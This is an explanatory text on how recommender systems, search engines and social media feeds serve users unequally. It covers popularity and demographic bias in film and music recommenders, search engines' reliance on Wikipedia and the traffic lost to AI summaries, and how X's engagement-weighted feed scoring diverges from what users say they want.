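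Popular items have the same advantage as heavy raters. A film with thousands of ratings has thousands of terms in the loss, while an obscure film's factors may depend on three people's ratings. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the disproportionate weight of popular items to the extra training updates they receive. That extra weight contributes to popularity bias, the tendency to recommend popular items too often, including to people who would prefer something else. People who see those recommendations may then rate the items, which makes the items look even more popular.

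### Accuracy by age and gender

Researchers usually test a recommender by hiding some of each person's ratings, training it on the rest and checking how high it ranks the hidden items. Many use data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site built by the GroupLens researchers at the University of Minnesota. One release contains about a million ratings of 3,900 films by 6,040 people who had joined by 2000, along with each person's age and gender. Later releases leave out age and gender, which helps explain why studies of whether recommenders serve some groups better than others keep using this one, even though it is about 25 years old.

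Ekstrand and Pera (2017), in *The Demographics of Cool*, used this release and listening records for about 359,000 users of the music service Last.fm. Most users in both datasets were men. The largest age group was 25 to 34 on MovieLens and 18 to 24 on Last.fm. They measured accuracy by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 point if the first hidden item is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, and so on.

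Several methods did slightly better for the dominant groups. On Last.fm, one method worked better for some age groups when it counted how often people played an artist, and better for others when it recorded only whether they had played the artist. Even small differences can matter when an operator chooses between methods, because the version with the best overall average will tend to be the one that suits the largest group.

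Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, examined the question more fully and again found differences between groups in both film and music data. These differences corresponded to group size in some cases but not others. *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (2021) repeated and extended the analysis, and found that recommendations were less accurate for women than for men and got steadily worse with users' age. People from countries with more users in the data got better recommendations.

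### Does more data mean better service?

The same researchers found two other good predictors of accuracy: how much a person had used the service and how popular the items she chose were. The first supports the idea that people who supply more data get better recommendations. The second suggests that the items they supply data about also matter.

In *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues (2019) sorted MovieLens users by the share of popular films among those they had rated. They counted a film as popular if it was in the top 20% by number of ratings. The bottom fifth of users were called "niche", and more than half of the films they had rated were unpopular. The top fifth were called "blockbuster" users, and more than 85% of the films they had rated were popular. On average, the niche users had rated the most films and the blockbuster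 users the fewest.

The researchers then compared the average popularity of the films a group had rated, *G*ₚ, with that of the films each method recommended to it, *G*ᵣ:

ΔGAP = (*G*ᵣ − *G*ₚ) / *G*ₚ

A value of zero means the recommendations are about as popular as the films people had chosen. Niche users had the largest increase with every real recommendation method tested, so the people who had contributed most got the recommendations least like their own records in popularity.

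The measure exaggerates this somewhat. If a niche user's films were rated by 10% of people on average and her recommendations by 30%, ΔGAP is 2. A blockbuster user who goes from 25% to 45% has the same 20-point rise but a ΔGAP of 0.8. Some niche users may also have ordinary tastes but have rated so many films that they ran out of popular ones. The researchers measured how popular each group's recommendations were, but not how accurate, so a niche user might have enjoyed the popular films she was offered.

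According to *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Book Recommendation* (2022), most methods gave readers with niche or diverse tastes less accurate recommendations and more popular books. The readers with the longest records again had diverse tastes and read many unpopular books. Popularity bias also affected readers of bestsellers, but to a different degree.

The matrix factorisation loss offers an explanation. A long record of ratings helps the system estimate a person's factors and also influences the factors of many items. But a reader of obscure novels can get a good recommendation only if the system has also estimated those novels' factors well, which takes ratings from other people. Her 500 ratings may give the system less information than a bestseller reader's 50 if hardly anyone else has rated the same books.

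Even similar people with similar records can get unequal service if the system doesn't capture what one of them needs. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) gives the example of a disabled traveller who has to set up filtering rules to get acceptable hotel rooms, while an able-bodied traveller who has given the system as many ratings does not.

### When a smaller group does better

Ekstrand and Pera repeated their test with a method designed to neutralise popularity bias. It picks the hidden test ratings item by item instead of person by person, so popular items no longer dominate the test. The recommendation methods were the same, but accuracy was now substantially higher for several smaller groups, especially age groups, than for the larger ones. The original test may therefore have favoured groups whose members like popular items, which are easy to guess. Ekstrand and Pera left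 open which test is closer to people's actual experience.

Training on less data can also help a smaller group. Schedl and Bauer (2017), in *Online Music Listening Culture of Kids and Adolescents*, tailored music recommendations to age groups on Last.fm. Accuracy improved for every age group up to 18 and fell for adults. Perhaps young listeners gained more from being compared with one another than they lost from having less data, while adults lost useful data without a similar gain.

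*Impacts of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children Across Domains* (Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues, 2025) revisits an earlier study of Last.fm data. In that earlier study, researchers trained recommenders once on everyone's data and once on children's alone, to see how far adults' data pulled recommendations away from children's favourite genres. It did so with some methods, but most matched children's tastes reasonably well, even though children supplied only 7% of the plays.

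The Last.fm data from that study is no longer available, so Ungruh and colleagues repeated the work with three other datasets. They left out anyone under 12, so "children" here means adolescents.

| Data | Children's share of users | Children's share of ratings, plays or other records |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens films | 3.68% | 2.83% |
| Book-Crossing books | 7.23% | 2.88% |
| Last.fm listening histories | 8.21% | 10.80% |

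A loss that counts records would give the young music listeners more influence than their share of users, and the young readers less than half of theirs. Ungruh and colleagues found that some differences between children and other users held across films, music and books, while others were specific to one domain or data set. How well a music site's recommender serves teenagers is therefore weak evidence of how well a bookshop's would.

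### Recommenders built on language models

A recommender can also use a language model, which is software trained on very large amounts of text. The operator might describe a person's history in words and have the model predict what she would like next. This helps with new items. A GroupLens server could predict nothing about an item until somebody had read it, but a language model can use the item's description or generate artificial ratings to train an ordinary recommender.

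*Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that language models used without further training often show weaker popularity bias than traditional recommenders. It also warns that language models can amplify this bias and introduce stereotypes from their training text. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) compared how often items with more and fewer records than average appeared among the models' right and wrong predictions, and concluded that popularity bias was still present.

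There is less evidence on differences between groups of people. *A Normative Framework for Benchmarking Consumer Fairness* (2024) tested a language model with no examples, one example or two. With two, the model did significantly better for older users in one condition (*p* = 0.022), the reverse of the pattern in the 2021 study. The largest gap between men and women could easily have been due to chance (*p* = 0.425). The age result could also be due to chance, because the researchers compared several conditions and one may reach that level by luck.

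### Corrections and their price

An operator can reweight the loss by multiplying each squared error by a number it chooses. Koren and colleagues suggested such weights to give less credence to ratings that advertising or manipulation may have distorted. An operator could also divide each person's squared errors by the number of ratings she gave, so that everyone counts equally.

In the example with a hundred light raters and three heavy ones, this would make the factor track endings. A hundred of the 103 people would get better predictions, but the average squared error per rating would rise from 0.4 to 0.6. The system would appear less accurate because this usual measure counts ratings instead of people.

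Reweighting can also leave nearly everyone worse off. In the version where all 103 people rate 20 films each, the operator would have to count each rating by the three at more than 33 times its normal weight to make the single factor track length. The average error would then rise from about 0.03 to 0.97. A second factor would remove the conflict between the three and everyone else, if there were enough data to estimate it.

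Calibration leaves the loss alone and changes the finished list. Harald Steck, a researcher at Netflix, proposed in 2018 that if 70% of the films a person has watched are action films and 30% are romances, her recommendations should keep roughly those proportions. The operator looks for the list with the best value of

(1 − *w*) × (total predicted score) − *w* × (mismatch with the person's record)

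and sets *w* according to how much accuracy it is willing to give up. The same method works for popularity. *The Impact of Popularity Bias on Fairness and Calibration in Recommendation* (2019) reports that the groups most affected by popularity bias also had the most poorly calibrated recommendations. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) likewise takes each user's own liking for popular items as the target.

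Say 30% of the films in a woman's record are unpopular, but all ten of her recommendations are popular. Calibration might swap three films with predicted ratings of 4.3 for three unpopular ones at 4.1. The average predicted rating of the list would fall by 0.06 stars. Her actual enjoyment might fall further or even rise, because the system has less data on unpopular films and its predictions for them are less reliable.

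The usual test is a poor way to settle this. If the woman has never come across an obscure film she would love, it can't be among her hidden ratings, so recommending it counts as a mistake. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* points out a related problem with clicks after launch. People click on what they are offered, so two groups can click equally often even if one would have preferred the other's list.

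The right correction also depends on whom the operator is trying to help. In *Matching Consumer Fairness Objectives & Strategies for RecSys*, Ekstrand and Pera (2022) argue for fitting the remedy to the particular problem instead of applying a standard one. They cite research showing that tastes in songs and books change from childhood to early adulthood. Giving extra weight to ratings from everyone under 18 could therefore improve recommendations for the many sixteen-year-olds on a service and still leave a twelve-year-old with songs meant for someone older.

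## What do search engines gain from volunteers' writing, and what do the writers get back?

Clicks and ratings help a ranking system choose among existing items, but somebody has to write those items first. For search engines, much of that writing comes from Wikipedia, the encyclopedia that anyone can edit. It had more than 66 million articles across all its languages in December 2025, according to Pew Research Center. Volunteers write the articles, and the non-profit Wikimedia Foundation runs the site.

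Wikipedia gives search engines good pages to show. In return, search engines send it visitors, a few of whom become editors or donors. Brent Hecht, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, and his colleagues examined this exchange in three studies between 2017 and 2020.

### Hiding Wikipedia from searchers

For *The Substantial Interdependence of Wikipedia and Google* (2017), McMahon, Johnson and Hecht built a browser extension that removed Wikipedia from Google's results. Twenty-two people from a university community used it on their own computers for two to three weeks. They knew that it logged their searches, but not that it changed the results.

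In each search session, the extension picked one of three versions of Google at random. The first was the ordinary page, with a short delay to match the loading time of the others. The second lacked the boxes in which Google displays material from Wikipedia, such as knowledge panels, which summarise the subject of a query, and rich answers, which respond directly to a question. The third also lacked the links to Wikipedia.

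The researchers measured the click-through rate, the share of results pages on which a person clicks at least one link. On pages where Google had returned a Wikipedia link, the rate was 26.1% with the link visible and 14.0% with it hidden. People who would have clicked on Wikipedia often clicked on nothing instead.

The two percentages make the evidence for this drop look stronger than it is. When the researchers treated every query as a separate observation, the drop was very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.01). But all the queries came from 22 people, and some people click much more than others. Once the researchers allowed for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.065). The estimated drop in the odds of a click (searches with a click divided by searches without one) was about 32% instead of 55%.

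A low click-through rate can also mean that searchers were served well. People in the study clicked less when a panel was present, presumably because it had already answered some people's questions. But hiding a link doesn't answer anyone's question, so the drop in clicks in this case probably does mean that searchers were worse off.

The participants were 23 years old on average, and most studied science, engineering or medicine, so they may have liked Wikipedia more than most people do. On the other hand, the extension could not remove Wikipedia's indirect benefits to Google, which used Wikipedia to start its Knowledge Graph and also uses it in ranking other sites.

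Wikipedia also depended heavily on Google. In the study, 84.5% of the 298 visits to Wikipedia pages came from a Google search. One participant said she went to Wikipedia only "because it is at the top" of the results.

### How often Wikipedia appears

Searchers can click on a Wikipedia result only if the search engine shows one. Vincent, Johnson and colleagues (2019) counted how often Google showed them in *Measuring the Importance of User-Generated Content to Search Engines*. They chose six types of query that mattered because many people typed them, advertisers paid a lot for them or the answers could affect people's lives. In January 2018 they ran 10 to 20 queries of each type from simulated locations in 40 US counties and saved the first page of results.

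| Type of query | Pages with a Wikipedia link | Pages with one in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Controversial topics | 90% | 51% |
| Trending | 81% | 50% |
| Most popular | 77% | 28% |
| Medical | 45% | 15% |
| Insurance | 29% | 8% |
| Loans | 25% | 0% |

Wikipedia appeared more often than any other site for the first three types. For the other three, the leading sites were WebMD, the insurer Progressive and the bank Wells Fargo. Advertisers bid as much as $514 for an ad click on an insurance query and $259 for one on a loan query, so Wikipedia was least prominent where ad clicks were worth most. Wikipedia may contribute to Google's income mainly indirectly, because people who get good answers about minimum wages or film stars have a reason to use the same search engine when they need a loan.

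Averaged over the six types, Wikipedia appeared on 58% of pages. The average weights each type equally, though people don't search for them equally often, and the researchers warn against treating it as a figure for all searches. The rate varied little by location, with a median difference of one percentage point between contrasting places, such as urban and rural counties.

Twitter came second to Wikipedia among sites that host users' writing, appearing on 30% of results pages. But the researchers read the 345 different social media results and judged that 95% were not user-generated, either because they copied something else or because professionals had produced them. Official corporate accounts supplied 73% of the links and political accounts another 14%. Counting every Twitter result as user-generated would have greatly overstated how much ordinary users contributed. The study left out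 forums such as Reddit and Stack Overflow, so it did not measure how much Google relied on people who write there.

### Other search engines and phones

In *A Deeper Investigation of the Importance of Wikipedia Links*, Vincent and Hecht (2020) added Bing, DuckDuckGo and mobile phones. They ran 432 queries from one American city: 100 of the most common, 282 that had trended in 2018 and 50 about medical problems. They recorded the position of every link in pixels instead of treating each page as a ranked list, so they could count links in the panels beside the list and work out which links a person could see without scrolling.

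On desktop computers, Wikipedia appeared on 80% to 84% of results pages for common queries and 67% to 72% for trending ones across Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. The search engines differed more on medical queries, with Wikipedia on 16% of Google's pages, about a quarter of Bing's and 54% of DuckDuckGo's. Vincent and Hecht suspect that Google and Bing chose to highlight other medical sources. If so, a search engine's operator can decide which kinds of queries to answer with volunteers' writing.

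Google's results also show why the position of a link matters.

| Google queries | Desktop: anywhere on page | Desktop: without scrolling | Phone: anywhere on page | Phone: without scrolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 83% | 80% | 86% | 2% |
| Trending | 67% | 54% | 67% | 23% |
| Medical | 16% | 8% | 20% | 6% |

For common queries on desktop, nearly all the Wikipedia links visible without scrolling were in the panel on the right. Phones have no right-hand column, which may explain why the links were further down the page on mobile. Counting links anywhere on the page would not have shown this difference.

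The high figures for common queries are also weaker evidence of Wikipedia's usefulness than they seem. The top five were "facebook", "youtube", "amazon", "gmail" and "google", and most people who type these want to visit the site rather than read about it. The trending queries, such as "How to vote" and "What is Fortnite", are better evidence that Wikipedia helps people find information. Even for those queries, a link may appear often but attract few clicks, and only the 2017 experiment tested what happened when the links were missing.

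### When nobody has written the article

If Wikipedia has no article on a subject, a search engine can't link to one or use it to build a panel. Vincent and colleagues cite earlier findings that English Wikipedia was missing more articles about women than about men and covered some places better than others. They infer that Google is less able to help people who search for the neglected subjects. This is plausible, but they didn't compare searches for subjects with and without articles, and other sites may fill some of the gaps.

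A recommender's operator can give extra weight to ratings from an underrepresented group, but reweighting can't supply a missing article. Volunteers choose their own subjects, so they may leave gaps. If railway enthusiasts write about every station on a branch line and nobody writes about the nurseries nearby, a search engine has better material for the enthusiasts than for parents.

The people making these choices are a tiny share of those who read the results. In its draft plan for 2026–27, the Wikimedia Foundation estimates that Wikipedia has about 1.5 billion readers and 273,000 editors, or one editor for every 5,500 readers. Vincent and colleagues note that firms that specialise in raising websites' search rankings have also edited Wikipedia pages to help their clients.

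Search engines can add their own distortions. An article has room to explain a dispute, but a panel may reduce it to one line. McMahon and colleagues cite a study that found Google panels labelling Taiwan an independent nation, although only a minority of countries recognise it as one.

### The paradox of reuse

In 2015 Dario Taraborelli, then head of research at the Wikimedia Foundation, described a problem he called the paradox of reuse. The more useful Wikipedia's content is to other services, the less reason people have to visit Wikipedia. People who read a summary on Google may never open the article, so they can't correct mistakes in it and don't see the fundraising banners, which at the time brought in almost 60% of the Foundation's revenue. If enough people stay away, the articles may get worse, and so may the search results that depend on them.

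McMahon and colleagues tested the first step in a second experiment. They paid 224 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to answer questions with Google. For some participants, the extension removed the boxes with Wikipedia content but left the links. On pages that originally had both, 11.1% of searches led to a Wikipedia visit when the boxes were shown, compared with 20.5% when they were removed. This difference remained significant when the researchers allowed for differences between participants, so it is firmer evidence than the drop in click-through in the first experiment.

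The boxes also changed which site people credited for their answers. With the boxes present, 52% said they had found their answer on Google and 22% on Wikipedia, compared with 9% and 34% without them. People who think Google wrote a summary are unlikely to wonder whether they could improve it.

But the experiment lasted only about 20 minutes, so it couldn't show whether people who get quick answers later search more often, and perhaps reach Wikipedia that way. In the Foundation's data from 2015, the share of its traffic that came from Google rose slightly. That is only weak evidence against the paradox, because the share can rise while the number of visitors falls.

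Studies of other websites also disagree about whether links bring Wikipedia more readers. One study, described in *TWikiL* (Meier, 2022), found that links on Reddit clearly increased views of the Wikipedia articles. *Examining Wikipedia With a Broader Lens* (Vincent, Johnson and Hecht, 2018) found that posts with Wikipedia links drew a lot of attention on Reddit and Stack Overflow but did not increase Wikipedia's page views or edits. The researchers estimated that Wikipedia was responsible for $1.7 million of the two sites' advertising revenue.

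There is less evidence for the second step, from fewer visitors to fewer editors. If panels kept ten million typical readers a month from visiting, Wikipedia would lose about 1,800 editors. But people who only want an actor's age are probably less likely than most readers to become editors, so the loss could be much smaller. On the other hand, McMahon and colleagues note that even if committed editors rarely arrive through Google now, it may have introduced them to Wikipedia.

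The numbers of active editors and new accounts have been falling, new accounts especially steeply, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Global Trends 2026* (2026). The Foundation connects this with AI tools, which reduce the number of people who see and follow links to Wikipedia, but its figures can't separate that cause from others. Registrations had also been unusually high in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic kept people at home, so some decline was likely anyway.

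### Summaries written by AI

A knowledge panel can supply a date or a short description. Google's AI summaries, called AI Overviews, can answer questions that previously required reading an article. As mentioned earlier, people who saw such a summary clicked through at a different rate from people who didn't, but this difference can't show how many clicks the summaries prevented.

Mehrzad Khosravi and Hema Yoganarasimhan of the University of Washington tried to make a fairer comparison, using visits from search engines to the same Wikipedia articles in English, German and French. Google turned on AI Overviews by default in the United States in May 2024, but had not done so in Germany or France by the time the study ended that December. If visits to an English article fell by 8% after May and visits to its German counterpart fell by 3%, the researchers would attribute the difference of about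 five percentage points to AI Overviews. Search Engine Journal's *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* describes their working paper, which has not yet been peer reviewed.

Across roughly half a million pairs of articles for each comparison, AI Overviews reduced search visits to English Wikipedia by an estimated 5.45% relative to the German edition and 4.82% relative to the French, or about 100 million visits a month. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic came from the United States, so if American readers accounted for the entire loss, their visits from search would have fallen by about 12% to 14%.

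The estimated size of the effect depends considerably on the method. An earlier version of the paper used daily page views and estimated a decline of about 15%. A comparison with Japanese articles over a shorter period gives 16.5%, though the researchers treat this only as support for the direction of the effect.

Google objects that Wikipedia's public data combines all search engines, so the study can't isolate Google. Yoganarasimhan replies that other search engines send little traffic and that the timing matches Google's launch. Her reply is fairly convincing, but if English readers also took up chatbots faster than German and French readers did after May 2024, the estimate would include visits lost to chatbots.

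### How many readers has Wikipedia lost?

According to Pew Research Center, the Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views were down roughly 8% from a year earlier. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper that Wikipedia's volunteers produce, cites an estimate by the analytics company Similarweb that Wikipedia lost more than 1.1 billion monthly visits, or 23%, between 2022 and 2025.

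The Signpost article questions whether AI summaries are the main cause, and blames a change in how young people get information: "Younger users don't search. They scroll." Some of the timing supports this. The period Similarweb measured begins about two years before AI Overviews became the default in the United States, and short videos were already becoming an important source of information. But a change in habits would not by itself explain why English search visits fell relative to German and French ones after May 2024, so both causes could be at work.

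Bots make the decline harder to measure. They produced more than 88 billion Wikipedia views in 2025, and some are mistaken for people. The Wikimedia Foundation says in *The New Era of Wikimedia Traffic* (November 2026) that human readership is falling, particularly because search engines send fewer readers. It can't give a precise figure because it has changed how it identifies bots. If it counts more bots as people in one year than in the next, human page views appear to fall even when the number of readers stays the same.

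The Foundation no longer expects the old traffic to return. Its draft plan says that nearly 90% of Wikipedia's visitors have historically come through Google search and that this traffic is in "structural decline". One of its targets is to keep the fall in page views from Google below 10% by the end of December, according to The Signpost.

Other publishers report traffic losses of 20% to 60%, with small ones hit hardest, according to the Wikimedia Foundation. These losses are self-reported and only partly due to AI summaries, so they are not comparable with the 5% estimate for Wikipedia, which tries to isolate the effect of the summaries.

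Fewer visits to Wikipedia can also mean fewer visits to the sites it links to. In *On the Value of Wikipedia as a Gateway to the Web*, Piccardi (2021) counted 43 million clicks in one month from English Wikipedia to outside websites. The websites' owners would have had to pay an estimated $7 million to $13 million for the same traffic through search advertising. Many of these visitors had come to Wikipedia from a search engine where they hadn't found what they needed.

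### Payment and refusal

Wikipedia's licence lets anyone, including companies, reuse its articles if they give credit and share the result on the same terms. Wikidata, the Foundation's database of facts, does not even require credit, which may be one reason the facts in Google's panels almost never had a citation in the 2017 study. The Foundation therefore has little power to forbid reuse, but it can charge for more convenient access. In 2021 it launched Wikimedia Enterprise, a paid service for companies that use its content in bulk. The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026) reports that the Foundation now charges companies such as Google and Meta and slows down some of the programs that copy its pages.

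These payments support the site, but they don't give editors a say in how Google uses their work. An editor who dislikes AI summaries can stop writing, but she can't take back the articles she has published under the licence. McMahon and colleagues suggested that Google could put buttons for editing and donating in its knowledge panels. Readers could then contribute without first visiting Wikipedia, but Google would have to agree.

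A newspaper that owns its articles has more legal power to refuse, though using that power may be expensive. Judge Mehta's ruling didn't make refusing any easier. A newspaper could block Google from its site, but it would lose its ordinary search visitors as well. If Wikipedia did the same, it would risk the source of nearly 90% of its past visitors to prevent a loss that the Washington researchers put at about 5% of its search traffic.

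## Why can a system that learns faithfully from its users still fail them?

The failures described so far came mostly from missing or lopsided data, such as too few ratings from older viewers or no article about the local nursery. But a ranking system can have plenty of data about a person, predict her behaviour accurately and still show her a list she would rather not have seen. Social media feeds are the most studied example.

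### How a feed is scored

A feed such as X's "For You" page starts from a pool of candidate posts. For each post, a model trained on past reactions predicts how likely this person is to like it, reply to it, report it and so on. The operator multiplies each of these probabilities by a weight and adds up the results:

score(*u*, *i*) = *w*₁ × P₁(*u*, *i*) + *w*₂ × P₂(*u*, *i*) + … + *w*ₙ × Pₙ(*u*, *i*)

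P₁(*u*, *i*) is the predicted chance that person *u* will have the first kind of reaction to post *i*, and *w*₁ is that reaction's weight. Posts with higher scores appear nearer the top. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a weighted sum of this kind as the usual method on large platforms, some of which also add predicted survey answers or penalties for posts that may break the rules.

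Twitter (now X) published the weights its recommendation algorithm gave to likes, retweets and replies in March 2023. No major platform had done so before, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us*. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* reported that a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets. Twitter soon halved the weight on replies to 13.5 retweets and kept a like at half a retweet, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*.

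Suppose the model makes these predictions for one person and two posts.

| Reaction | Weight | Friend's holiday photo | Insult aimed at a political party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 5% |
| Retweet | 1 | 2% | 1% |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Score | | 0.255 | 0.845 |

She is four times as likely to like the photo, but the insult scores more than three times as high because she might reply to argue with it. If the weight on replies were 1, the photo would score higher, at 0.130 to the insult's 0.095. Raising that weight above 1.7 puts the insult first, even though nothing about her has changed.

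Some weights are negative. According to helloai's *X Just Open Sourced Its Algorithm*, a predicted report had a weight of about −369 in 2023. If the model also predicted a one-in-500 chance that this person would report the insult, the insult's score would fall by 0.738 to 0.107, below the photo's. Whether the formula protects her from the insult therefore depends on how well the model predicts when she will report a post, which she rarely does.

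### Who supplies what

The model learns from users' reactions how likely each kind of reaction is, but the operator decides how much weight each kind gets. The operator can change these weights at any time, as Facebook did in 2018 when it began to favour posts that started conversations. The operator may learn from users' reactions that an insult will draw replies, but not whether a reply should count as much as 27 retweets or only one.

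The operator can also adjust the score after adding it up. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan warned that these posts would not necessarily get two to four times as many readers, because the effect on reach depends on how people respond to them.

X has since released newer code several times. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the January 2026 release "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). That release replaced most of the hand-written rules with one large model, but xAI's *X algorithm*, the description that accompanies the code, still defines the final score as a weighted combination of predicted reactions. A better model can predict reactions more accurately, but somebody at X still has to choose the weights.

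In August 2026 X released much more of the code, including the weights for different signals, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post explaining this code, counts about sixty predictions. A like still has a weight of 0.5, a reply now has 5, copying a post's link has 20 and a report has −234. On likes and replies alone, the insult would still outscore the photo, 0.325 to 0.150. X then multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the person doesn't follow the account, and lowers the scores of further posts by the same author so that no single author fills the feed.

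Narayanan was glad that the 2023 formula apparently ignored whether people paused on a tweet while scrolling, since people can't help staring at some things they would never choose to share. The 2026 code, however, adds 0.004 to a post's score for each second a person is predicted to spend on it.

The blogger read the code with the help of AI, and outsiders can't confirm that X's servers run exactly what the company published. In 2023 the code didn't include the weights, because Twitter changed them too often. The weights multiply predictions of what the viewer will do, not counts of what others have done. A report therefore doesn't subtract a fixed amount from a post's score, though it may change what the model later predicts. The blog post corrects the popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which people got by dividing 234 by 0.5.

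### What people do and what they want

Scoring posts this way makes sense if people's reactions show what they want. Economists use the term "revealed preferences" for preferences inferred from people's choices. Lazar and colleagues contrast these with considered preferences, the choices a person would make with adequate information, a wider set of options and enough self-control. Any of these conditions can be missing online. A man may share a story because he doesn't know it is false, read angry posts because the feed contains little else, or watch videos until two in the morning because he can't stop.

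Michael Ekstrand and Martijn Willemsen made an early case against relying on behaviour alone in *Behaviorism Is Not Enough* (2016). They argued that researchers built and judged recommenders almost entirely by watching what people did, and should also listen to what people said. For example, someone trying to eat better may have a long history of ordering pizza. A system that accurately predicts her next order will offer her more pizza, when she may want help changing what she eats.

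### One user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) turned this argument into a mathematical model. It compares an operator to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping somebody will take the bowl away.

In the model, every user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and only the reflective self's preferences count as her welfare. She looks at one item after another.

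- Each item is worth *v* on average to the reflective self while her interest lasts. Looking at it costs her *W*, the value of whatever else she could have done with the time.
- After each item, her interest lasts for another one with probability *q*. On average she wants 1/(1 − *q*) items.
- Each item also has a probability *p* of hooking the impulsive self, who then goes on to the next item before the reflective self can decide to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's moreishness.

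Her visit therefore has two parts. While her interest lasts, both selves are content to continue and she gains *v* − *W* per item. Once it runs out she gains nothing from further items, but she can leave only when an item fails to hook her. On average that takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items, each of which costs her *W*. Adding the two parts gives

expected items per visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

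expected welfare per visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective self knows roughly what a visit is worth and stays away altogether if the second number is negative.

The operator in this model wants to make the user as happy as possible, but it can see only how long she stays, so it assumes that longer visits are better. With *v* at 2 and *W* at 1, four versions of a feed compare as follows.

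| Feed | *q* | *p* | Items per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interest lasts longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Most moreish she will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

Two of these feeds keep her for ten items. One gives her twice the welfare of the original and the other gives her none, but the operator can't tell them apart from the length of her visits. If the operator makes the last feed any more moreish, she quits. Her visits would grow steadily longer and then stop, much as some of the heaviest users of social media suddenly delete their accounts.

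Moreishness isn't always bad, because content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable. Suppose *v* is 2 + *p*, with *q* still at 0.8. As *p* increases, her welfare rises to a peak of about 6.5, when *p* is 0.55 and she looks at about six items. An operator that pursues longer visits will keep raising *p* to about 0.9, at which point she looks at more than fourteen items and her welfare has fallen to zero.

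Longer visits can be worse even for a user with no impulsive self. Suppose a woman wants to fix a tap, and we subtract 1 per video for her time. Five short videos worth 3 each leave her with a welfare of 10, while ten rambling ones worth 1.5 each leave her with 5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the feed with the longest visits can differ from the best feed in only two ways. Either it is more moreish, or it takes longer and offers less value per item. When no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare.

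The model shows that good intentions aren't enough, so a feed without advertising could fail in the same way. It can't show how common the problem is, because *p* and *q* are invented and nobody observes them directly. It also assumes that people know what a visit is worth and leave when it isn't worth it. Someone whose friends are all on one platform may find it hard to leave.

More behavioural data would not solve this problem. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that observation alone can't reveal both how rational a person is and what she prefers. A man who watches ten videos may be rational and have wanted ten, or weak-willed and have wanted five, and a system can't tell which without assuming something about him or asking him.

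### Asking Twitter's users

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm chose for each person, and the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed.

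The participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order. They judged what each tweet's author was feeling, and said how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was hostile to the other side and whether the tweet had changed how they felt about either side. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

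The table gives the differences between the engagement-ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations, which measure how much answers typically vary. A difference of about 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

| Outcome | Difference with engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
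| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or own side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The last two rows matter most for the argument about behaviour. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. Yet people preferred its tweets only slightly overall, and for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed. If time spent showed what people wanted, their preference for the ranked tweets should have been clear.

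So the study supports a narrower criticism than critics often make. Twitter's algorithm served its users badly on politics, but barely so on everything else combined. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, because Twitter wanted them to come back. It made them happier, by 0.12 standard deviations, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

The researchers then built each person a third feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that she said she most wanted to see. These feeds contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's. But nearly all the reduction in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on her opponents stayed about as common. Following people's stated wishes would have made their feeds calmer but more one-sided. With only about twenty tweets to choose from, though, there may have been few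 polite ones from the other side.

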